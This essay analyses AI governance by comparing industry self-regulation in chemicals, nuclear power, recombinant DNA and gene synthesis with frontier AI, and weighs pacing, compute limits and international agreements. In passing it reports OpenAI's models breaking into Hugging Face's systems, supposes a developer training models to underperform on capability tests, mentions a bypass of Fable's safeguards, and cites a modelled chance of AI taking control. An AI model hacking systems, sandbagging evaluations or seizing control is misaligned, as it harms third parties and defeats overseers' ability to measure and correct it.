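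*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It used the emissions that American factories must report to the government, and followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with an estimate of what a facility of its size and type would normally emit.

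Companies that were dirty by this measure were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known ones. From 1990 onwards, members also improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left. The evidence is therefore fairly good that the programme did not speed up its members' improvement, and weaker that it slowed them down. The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade. It improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

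A scheme without sanctions can suffer from adverse selection, meaning that it attracts poor performers because they benefit most from membership. If outsiders see only that a company belongs, every member gets the reputation of the average member, which helps a dirty company and may hurt a clean one. A dirty company is also more likely to face a lawsuit or a protest, and can then cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. A second problem is moral hazard, because a company that has joined can adopt the procedures on paper and save the effort of carrying them out.

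The data fit this account but don't prove it. Most of the 1990 members had presumably joined the association before the programme existed, so they can't have joined to hide behind it. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. Their slow improvement is stronger evidence against the programme than how dirty they were at the start.

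Outsiders could check the results because the emissions data were public, but members had little to fear from a bad result. The association later replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Nuclear operators as each other's insurers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. A panel that President Carter set up recommended that the industry form a body to improve safety (Claims Journal, *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010). The operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979.

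Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. The operators also had a direct financial interest in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law on nuclear liability, they all contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact".

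Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 operators would share a $5 billion loss equally, and that one careless operator has a 1% chance of causing it in any year. That operator's carelessness then costs each of the other 49 an average of $1 million a year, so together they would gain by spending up to $49 million a year to make its plant safe.

INPO sends its own experienced staff and people from other operators to inspect each plant. Its reports are confidential, but it shows the chief executives a ranking of the operators at an annual conference, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, says that INPO can take a problem to a company's board, that its ratings affect insurance premiums, and that its pressure can lead to a shutdown. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would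 find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO could also appeal to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Even with these means of pressure, some members still challenged INPO during its first five years. The industry's senior executives then reviewed INPO and gave it more authority.

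The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, judged the scheme a surprising success. Unlike the evidence on chemicals, the evidence for this can't come from comparing members with non-members, because INPO inspected every American plant. The federal regulator also supervised the same plants, so INPO's effect is hard to separate from the regulator's. Nuclear operators also competed much less than chemical companies did, so one operator could teach another to run a reactor safely without risking the loss of its customers.

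### Biologists who stopped for seven months

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend some of this work. The request covered the experiments that seemed most dangerous, which involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

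Many scientists protested the pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments, but they all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar, California. They graded experiments by risk, allowed most of them under suitable containment and kept the most dangerous off-limits, according to the Center for Genetics and Society.

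Of the four cases, this one is closest to a pause in AI development, because people stopped doing work they wanted to do. They lost some months and perhaps the chance to publish first. Few had money at stake, although commercial interest was beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and two years later one of the technique's inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech.

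Nobody inspected the laboratories, so a secret breach might have left no record. But scientists gain from an experiment mostly by publishing it, which would have revealed the breach to everyone in the field. An AI developer can profit from forbidden research without publishing it, by using the results in its next model. The scientists also depended heavily on government grants, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research.

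### Screening orders for DNA

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order, and a customer could use it to build a dangerous virus. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian had a company deliver a harmless fragment of the smallpox genome to a London house. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that seven companies formed a consortium that summer to coordinate their precautions, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

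In 2009 two of the largest gene synthesis companies proposed a faster and cheaper way to screen orders, without human experts. Critics objected that it was less effective than what many companies already did, and the two withdrew it within months. That November they and three other companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both orders and customers. Criticism alone can therefore stop competitors from lowering a standard when the savings are small.

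According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the consortium suggests that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity to make DNA, but nobody knows what share of DNA companies screen their orders. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites experts' estimate that 20% of orders go unscreened. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) found that by 2024 large companies commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Leading Chinese manufacturers such as BGI have joined the consortium, although China has no national screening policy.

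Companies that sell synthetic DNA without screening save money and may win orders from those that screen. The savings are modest. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) cites a study that put the cost of checking a customer at $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI's help. But a company that screens gets almost nothing in return, because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a weapon, and investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, the head of a DNA company that screens, wants Congress to make his competitors do the same.

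Catching a company that doesn't screen is fairly easy, since anyone can place a test order. IFP's researchers had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to a shared office, and nobody asked any questions. In IFP's model of an attacker looking for a supplier, raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% has almost no benefit, because the attacker can still easily find one that doesn't. The benefit grows rapidly once the share passes 50% to 60%, particularly if the attacker can't tell which companies screen.

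Government support came late. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy DNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a federal agency will test the suppliers' screening and that buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded buyers. Such rules can also influence companies abroad. A German supplier told IFP that it had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

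Nucleic acid providers that already screen orders have a reason to support a law requiring it. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) argues that once most of an industry has adopted a standard, enforcing it gives the companies that adopted it an advantage over rivals that had been undercutting them. In June 2026 a public letter asked Congress to make screening mandatory. Sam Altman was one of the signatories, so he evidently does not think voluntary restraint is enough in that industry.

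### What four cases can support

Four cases are too few to separate one cause from another. Nuclear operators shared liability, had a strong regulator, were few in number and faced little competition, so their record cannot show which of these mattered most. The sample is also biased towards success. INPO and the Asilomar conference are famous partly because people think they worked, while an industry code that nobody followed is likely to be forgotten.

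The chemical and nuclear schemes both began after a major accident. They are evidence of what companies will do once the public is angry, but they provide little evidence of whether companies will restrain themselves before a first disaster, as most plans for AI require.

Speed and money make self-restraint harder in AI. INPO needed about five years to establish its authority, whereas one American AI developer's lead over another often lasts only a few months. None of the commercial schemes involved a whole industry halting development of its most valuable product. The biologists did halt their work, but most of them were not running businesses. If anything, these differences suggest that AI developers would voluntarily do less than the groups that succeeded.

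### Frontier AI on the same points

| Case | Who bore the cost | Who could detect cheating | Sanction | Government's role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to the late 1990s | Each member | Analysts using public emissions data | Expulsion, never used | Required emissions reports, but did not enforce the codes | Members improved no faster than others |
| Nuclear operators (INPO) | Each operator, with liability for accidents shared | Inspectors from INPO and other operators | Ranking, insurance costs, pressure on boards | A regulator able to shut plants | Probably a large gain in safety |
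| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Scientists, in lost time | Colleagues, once the work was published | Loss of reputation | Paid for much of the research | Apparently full compliance for seven months |
| Gene synthesis screening | Each company that screened | Anyone placing a test order | None for most of its history | Voluntary guidance, then conditions on federal funding | Most large companies screen, many small ones do not |
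| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Each developer, in revenue and position | Evaluators with partial access at Anthropic and OpenAI | Little beyond bad publicity for most promises | State disclosure laws, informal federal pressure, bills in Congress | Cheap promises often kept, costly ones rewritten |

In an essay for Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later listed three features that effective schemes share. They use outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, to discipline their members. They have clear and impartial checks, often by third parties, and they have a forum where members can revise the rules. AI developers have such a forum in the Frontier Model Forum, and Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to give outside evaluators access. Discipline is the weakest of the three, since even the White House accord has no penalties.

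AI developers' promises share some of Responsible Care's main weakness, since a company could advertise that it had signed the 2023 White House commitments whether or not it kept them. Unlike in the chemical industry, though, there is little sign that the worst performers were the most eager to join, because the leading developers scored best in Wang and colleagues' audit.

Violations are harder to detect in AI than in gene synthesis. A customer can test the safeguards of a model on sale, much as IFP tested DNA suppliers, but such tests cannot show whether a developer has paused training. Checking that requires access to the company's computers and records, so in this respect developers are more like nuclear operators than DNA suppliers.

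AI looks promising for self-regulation in one respect, because only a handful of companies are at the frontier and each can watch the others closely. But they don't share the financial consequences of one another's accidents, as nuclear operators do. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, no law required Anthropic or Google to pay for the damage. A developer might win customers after a rival's accident, unless the accident were bad enough to bring strict regulation on everyone. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for what their own models do, which would give them a reason to be careful but no direct stake in their rivals' safety. A shared fund like the nuclear operators' would give them that stake and a reason to want inspectors in one another's laboratories.

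In gene synthesis, the White House used the government's spending power without waiting for Congress, which suggests a quicker remedy for AI. It could refuse to buy AI from developers that do not give independent evaluators access. But when it cut off Anthropic in February 2026, it was punishing a developer for insisting on limits.

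## Which plans survive if developers defect

A developer defects if it refuses a constraint, secretly breaks it, or rewrites or abandons it once it becomes costly. Meta has already refused to sign the European code of practice. Anthropic has rewritten its pledge to halt, and did so before any rival had made the pledge too costly to keep. A plan can still do some good without a developer's cooperation, but how much varies greatly between plans.

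Cooperation can fail in four ways. A single developer may refuse while the rest comply, or the leading developer may be the one that refuses. All the developers may sign an agreement and then cheat or rewrite its terms. Dangerous work may also move to other countries or to openly released models, whose weights anyone can download and no company can take back.

### The weakest, the sum and the best

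The economist Jack Hirshleifer classified public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped provide them, by how individual contributions combine. In a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone benefits. If each family on an island maintains its own stretch of sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch. In a summation good, such as cleaner air, contributions add up. In a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

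A joint pause is close to a weakest-link good if any developer that carries on could cause a catastrophe, because a single defector could defeat it. Slowing down is more like a summation good if each developer adds its own share of danger, as in Gan's model, because each one that slows down reduces the total. Finding a method for making AI safer is a best-shot good, because only one group has to succeed, but the benefit also depends on developers using the method.

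Suppose there are six frontier developers, and each complies with probability p, independently of the others. A plan that needs all six to comply succeeds with probability p⁶, and a plan that needs only one to comply succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁶.

| Developers the plan needs | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 53% | 1.6% | Less than 0.01% |
| At least four | 98% | 34% | 1.7% |
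| Any one | More than 99.9% | 98% | 74% |

Six developers that are each very likely to comply will all do so only about half the time. For a 90% chance of full compliance, each would have to be about 98% reliable. If each is as likely to refuse as to comply, a plan that needs everyone is almost hopeless and a plan that needs anyone is almost certain to find a taker. (Success here means only that enough developers comply, not that the plan then averts a disaster.)

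Developers' decisions are correlated, because the same accident, election or change in investor mood affects all of them, and many will hold back only if their rivals do. Suppose that half the time conditions favour restraint and each developer complies with probability 0.9, and that the other half of the time each complies with probability 0.1. Each developer's overall chance of complying is still 50%, but the chance that all six comply is 27%, compared with 1.6% if they decided independently. The chance that at least one complies is 73%, compared with 98%. Assuming independence therefore understates the chance that a joint pause will work and overstates the chance for plans that need only one volunteer.

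The type of good may also affect p. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* found that people left the work to others least in weakest-link games and most in best-shot games. In a weakest-link case such as a sea wall, someone who neglects their part gets flooded too, while in a best-shot case such as a vaccine, each laboratory can hope that another will find it. This is only mildly encouraging for a joint pause, because a developer that refuses to pause may win its rivals' customers, an incentive that the sea wall case lacks.

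### Stopping alone

A plan for unilateral restraint already assumes that other developers will carry on, so their refusal to join does not defeat it. How much it achieves depends on who stops. A leader that stops can keep the frontier from advancing until another developer catches up. If the leader refuses and a follower stops, the frontier advances as before, and the only benefit to the public is avoiding any danger that the follower's own models would have added.

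The developer can also change its mind. Anthropic decides for itself when its pretraining delay ends, and the plan has no substitute for its consent. Outsiders can make a retreat more embarrassing by having embedded evaluators report it. They can also make restraint cheaper, for instance if governments prefer to buy from careful developers. Even if Anthropic keeps to the delay, it brings no further benefit once foreign and openly released models catch up.

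### Pausing together

A joint pause can still be worthwhile if one developer refuses. It lasts until the most capable refuser reaches the point where the others stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers trail the leader by one, three, five, eight and twelve months. If only the last of them refuses, the pause lasts up to a year. If only the second-placed developer refuses, it lasts a month. If the leader refuses, the frontier keeps advancing and the companies that stopped fall further behind. Using p⁶ treats every refusal as total failure, which understates the value of a pause that only a straggler rejects. Organizers of a pause should worry most about the two or three developers at the front.

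But the others might not wait for the refuser to catch up. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both allow weaker precautions when a rival is careless. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project in July 2026, acknowledges that voluntary limits on risk have the same weakness, because one company's defection could send everyone back to racing.

If all the developers sign and some cheat, the pause depends on fast detection and penalties, as it does in formal models, but antitrust law makes those risky to write into a contract. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, could reduce that risk. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies in the interest of national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey from the Institute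 for Law & AI, suggests that developers could use Section 708 to agree on a pause or on a set pace for larger training runs.

Section 708 does not oblige anyone to sign. But an offer of approval would remove an obstacle that developers cite, and their response would show how much it had held them back. The offer would require a willing president and a law still in force. As of February 2026, Congress had extended the Defense Production Act only through September 2026, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

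### Limits on computing power

A law replaces the developer's consent with a penalty. The AI Futures Project proposes four rules that the US government could impose on American developers:

1. A temporary pause, under which companies could use their computing power only to serve outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable.
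3. A lag, under which a model could help with AI research only if its training had ended at least, say, nine months earlier.
4. A cap on risk, under which outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1% a month.

It would start with the pause, move to either the minimum shares or the lag, and adopt the cap on risk once competent assessors existed.

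The first two rules are suited to unwilling developers because an auditor can count computing power without judging anyone's motives. A company might still disguise work on capabilities as safety research, so the AI Futures Project would make it publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share. A company that cheated would then be paying for research that its competitors could use. Other loopholes are harder to close. A developer could pay a customer to generate training data and buy the data back, so the rule would have to forbid that too. It could stockpile data before a pause, and its human researchers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. It might also train its models to do badly on purpose when the government measures their capabilities.

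Auditors could catch much of this if the company could not revoke their access. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that METR's access to Anthropic, the example the proposals rely on, is voluntary. The reader added that a company could cooperate while the findings had little effect on it, then narrow the access when an audit threatened to constrain its training. Another reader replied that bank examiners have a statutory right of access and can arrive unannounced. Evaluators would need the same right for a compulsory rule to work on a hostile developer.

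A domestic law does not bind Chinese developers. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because they learn so much from American models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI had earlier put it at around six months. So the law might gain six months to a year, which is at best the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hopes for. An American company could try to leave the country, but it would need chips and skilled staff wherever it went, and the US government already controls some exports of both.

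Compliance would not make AI safe either. In the AI Futures Project's illustration of a cap on risk, racing at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control. The cap reduces this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China.

### Can the US government already slow developers down?

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require pacing today with "essentially no further preparation", though it adds that some of its proposals may need Congress to act. Readers objected that no statute mentions training runs or shares of computing power, and most of the legal literature supports them. The Institute for Law & AI considered whether existing powers could support a full system for licensing frontier models, and its short answer was no. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise conclude that the authority must come from Congress.

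The Defense Production Act comes closest. It allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and in theory the government could use this power to reserve advanced chips for companies that met its conditions. The Institute for Law & AI says such a use would be unprecedentedly aggressive and is unlikely. Governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when they used it to ration metals such as copper and aluminium. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers under vague statutes, and recently struck down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs on such grounds. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests that the allocation power might be more appropriate in an emergency. The power looks poorly suited to a speed limit meant to last for years.

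The government has already acted without a clear answer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The public got Fable 5 back after 18 days (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

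Giving the government's side, former White House adviser David Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, sets out both accounts and considers the facts unclear. If Sacks is right about the request, Anthropic refused a costly constraint when the government asked for it, then accepted a harsher one as soon as the government ordered it.

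The order's legal basis was uncertain. Export rules cover the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner, but someone who prompts a model receives only its answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and calls it a considerable stretch to treat an exchange with a model as a release. One of Anthropic's customers sued. Anthropic had already lost 18 days of sales, whatever a court might have decided, so even a legally doubtful order can restrain a developer for a while.

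But the June order does not show that the government can slow AI development. It restricted who could use two models and did not bar Anthropic from training others. The government also reportedly had no plans to treat comparable models from other companies the same way. An order that binds only one developer has the main weakness of unilateral restraint, which is that the developer's rivals carry on.

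New legislation could be slow. One reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals estimated four to six years from the first draft of a bill to an enforceable rule, including the 12 to 24 months agencies often take to write the rule. Another replied that Congress passed emergency laws within days of the September 2001 attacks and early in the pandemic. Both can be right, because Congress moves quickly after a disaster, but plans for pacing are supposed to work before one. A bill drafted in advance would at least be ready after a smaller accident. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, legislators from both parties responded within weeks with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, as Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reported.

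The First Amendment limits what even Congress can do. Mark and Scher argue that classifying AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A limit on how companies use their chips therefore seems easier to defend in court than a ban on publishing research.

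### Governments that have to be willing

Compulsion removes the need for developers to consent, but it requires a government that has the legal authority, can detect violations and is willing to act against companies that lobby it. This can be more likely to work, since one government can bind six developers. But an American law needs the approval of the House, the Senate (in practice, 60 of its 100 members) and the president. Passing one is therefore itself rather like a weakest-link good, because developers can stop a bill by winning over only the House, the Senate or the president.

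Detecting defection takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require developers to submit their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. The Center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the Center missed its deadline. An unwilling developer would only have to wait, and Congress could defeat the rule without repealing it, by leaving the Center too underfunded to meet its deadlines.

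Governments can fall into the same race as companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes policymakers who remove safeguards because they fear that a rival power will dominate AI. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might control AI, predicts that the United States will not slow frontier development without an agreement that includes China, though it may restrict particular uses that are risky and offer little advantage. The pause in cryptography research fits this prediction well. A general slowdown would contradict it, but none has happened so far.

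A government may even use its powers to oppose restraint by developers. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour. Planners who want a president to have strong emergency powers over developers should expect some presidents to use those powers to speed AI up.

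The present system leaves much to officials' discretion. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system that the administration runs under an unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. Rasser wants Congress to replace such arrangements with a review agency that has defined emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry. The Cato Institute (2026), which favours limited government, warns that officials who can approve models would probably punish companies they dislike. The warning is reasonable, but Anthropic lost its models for 18 days without any such agency, so refusing to create one does not remove the danger. Legislators could reduce it by choosing rules that leave less to judgement. A minimum share of computing power applies equally to every frontier developer, whereas an assessor's risk estimate is easier to skew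 against one of them.

### Agreements between countries

An international agreement is the only type of plan meant to deal with foreign developers directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out the MIRI draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They expect that if the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would catch up in a couple of years. The halt is therefore a weakest-link good, only as effective as the least compliant state allows, and the draft relies on the two powers to bring in or suppress the rest.

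A company that refused to comply would face enforcement by its own government and would struggle to hide. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary chip registration because some owners would refuse and each government would assume that the other was hiding chips.

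Better algorithms would gradually weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. The draft therefore also bans some research, and inspectors would interview the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do that research. A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips, and in the United States it would face the constitutional objection that Mark and Scher raise.

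If the United States or China refuses, the agreement fails. No higher authority can compel either, so only fear of the outcome, or of each other, can make an unwilling government join. Scher and colleagues think that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and other planners place a similar hope in companies. They propose starting with less demanding steps, such as transparency measures, and building up. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a research organization in Washington, similarly recommended that the United States use its existing talks with China to draw up guidelines on automated AI research and prepare ways to verify them. Such preparation would still be useful if one government refused at first and later changed its mind.

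### Safety research that others can use

Safety research needs cooperation from the fewest developers. If one company, university or nonprofit finds a better way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, every developer can use it, including those that refused to do the research. Governments and charities can pay for such work if no developer will.

Once a method exists, developers will adopt it out of self-interest if it takes few resources to use or improves the product. If it makes a model slower or less capable, each developer has a reason to leave it out unless its rivals include it, so the plan again depends on the willingness premise. The AI Futures Project gives the example of safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, which companies would want to coordinate on. The best-shot good then becomes a weakest-link one, because a single developer that skips the method could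 still build the dangerous model.

Funders who doubt that developers will cooperate should therefore favour research that makes safety cheaper, even over research that would achieve more but at a cost few developers would accept. This fits Anthropic's experience, since it adopted the affordable ASL-3 safeguards but dropped its promise to wait for costlier ones. Published research can also reach foreign developers. It helps less with openly released models, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards.

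### A few committed employees

The small safety team in Greenblatt's Plan D can study the company's models, improve monitoring and argue for precautions that place little burden on the company. It can do this as long as management tolerates the work, regardless of what rivals do.

An internal safety team can protect against risks only at the company that employs it. If the leading developer won't tolerate such a team, there will be none where it would have mattered most. Managers can also withdraw a team's resources without announcing it, as members of OpenAI's superalignment team said happened to them. Employees can partly make up for these weaknesses by telling a government office what they know. *Radical Optionality*, a list of capacities that governments should build in advance, recommends secure channels and protection from retaliation for employees who report risks to public safety.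 But a report is useful only if the office that receives it is able and willing to act.

### Defences outside the laboratories

Other plans assume that somebody will build dangerous models, and aim to limit the damage. Software companies can repair vulnerabilities before attackers find them, DNA suppliers can screen their orders, and health agencies can detect outbreaks sooner. These measures rely on public money, regulation and the defenders' own interest, so no frontier developer has to agree to slow down. These are also the only plans that deal directly with models already in circulation. Export controls, by contrast, generally do not apply to software that anyone can freely download, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

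Developers can still help or hinder defenders. If Anthropic had not given them early access to Mythos Preview, they would have had to wait for another company's model. Some defences can fail even if developers cooperate, since an attacker needs only one DNA supplier that does not screen.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be enough. Some technologies favour the attacker, and biological weapons may be one of them. Even where defence eventually wins, there may be a dangerous period before defenders catch up. And stronger defences would not stop a superintelligent AI that invented methods nobody had prepared for. These objections are persuasive for superintelligence, but weaker for criminals using models a little better than today's. Stronger defences would reduce the harm those criminals do, whether or not the other plans worked.

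### What governments still need from developers

Supporters of cooperation also argue that even a compulsory plan needs the companies' help. Developers learn about new capabilities first, and some of what they know is hard to convey to a regulator even when they must share information, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) adds that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, and that detailed rules may discourage them from trying. A resentful company could obey the letter of the law without volunteering information or ideas.

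The argument is right that governments need expertise, but they can get it without the developers' consent. They can question a company's employees, place evaluators inside it and hire people who used to work there. The Defense Production Act already lets agencies recruit outside the normal civil service at higher pay. It also helps that only a few firms build frontier systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this lets the government follow their work without a huge increase in its capacity.

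How much goodwill a government needs from developers depends on the rule it chooses. An auditor can check that a company spends 70% of its computing power on customers with records and some technical skill, but judging whether a new model is safe enough to train requires the developer's best understanding of the model, which the developer has a strong incentive to present favourably. The simpler rule is harder to evade but wastes more. The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that rules fixing shares of computing power would gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, when the time is least valuable.

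In July the AI Futures Project thought that a cap on risk would be ideal if a government could run it well. By December, Lifland preferred to limit computing power, at least for now. If a planner expects developers to resist, it seems better to start with simple limits and leave finer judgements until assessors have shown that they can withstand pressure from the companies.

### The plans against the four failures

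| Type of plan | One developer refuses | The leader refuses | All sign, then cheat or rewrite | Work moves abroad or to open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral restraint | Still gains up to the lead of the developer that stops | Followers' restraint barely slows the frontier | The developer can end it at will | Gains nothing more once those models catch up |
| Voluntary joint pause | Lasts until the refuser catches up, or less if others give up | Fails | Fails without fast detection and penalties | Same as for a domestic refuser |
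| Domestic law and limits on computing power | Holds if the government enforces it | Holds, if the government can resist a powerful company | Depends on auditors that companies cannot dismiss | Gains perhaps six to twelve months on China; cannot recall open models |
| International agreement | Holds if the company's government enforces it | Holds against a company; fails if the United States or China refuses | Depends on inspections, sanctions and, finally, force | Covers countries that join or yield; existing open models remain |
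| Shared safety research | Others can still produce it | The leader may not use costly methods | Matters only if developers promised to use the results | Foreign developers can adopt it; users can strip it from open models |
| Committed employees | No protection at that company | No protection where it matters most | Managers can withdraw support quietly | No effect |
| Society's defences | Mostly unaffected | Defenders may lose early access to the best model | Mostly unaffected | Still reduce harm, but may fail against the strongest attacks |
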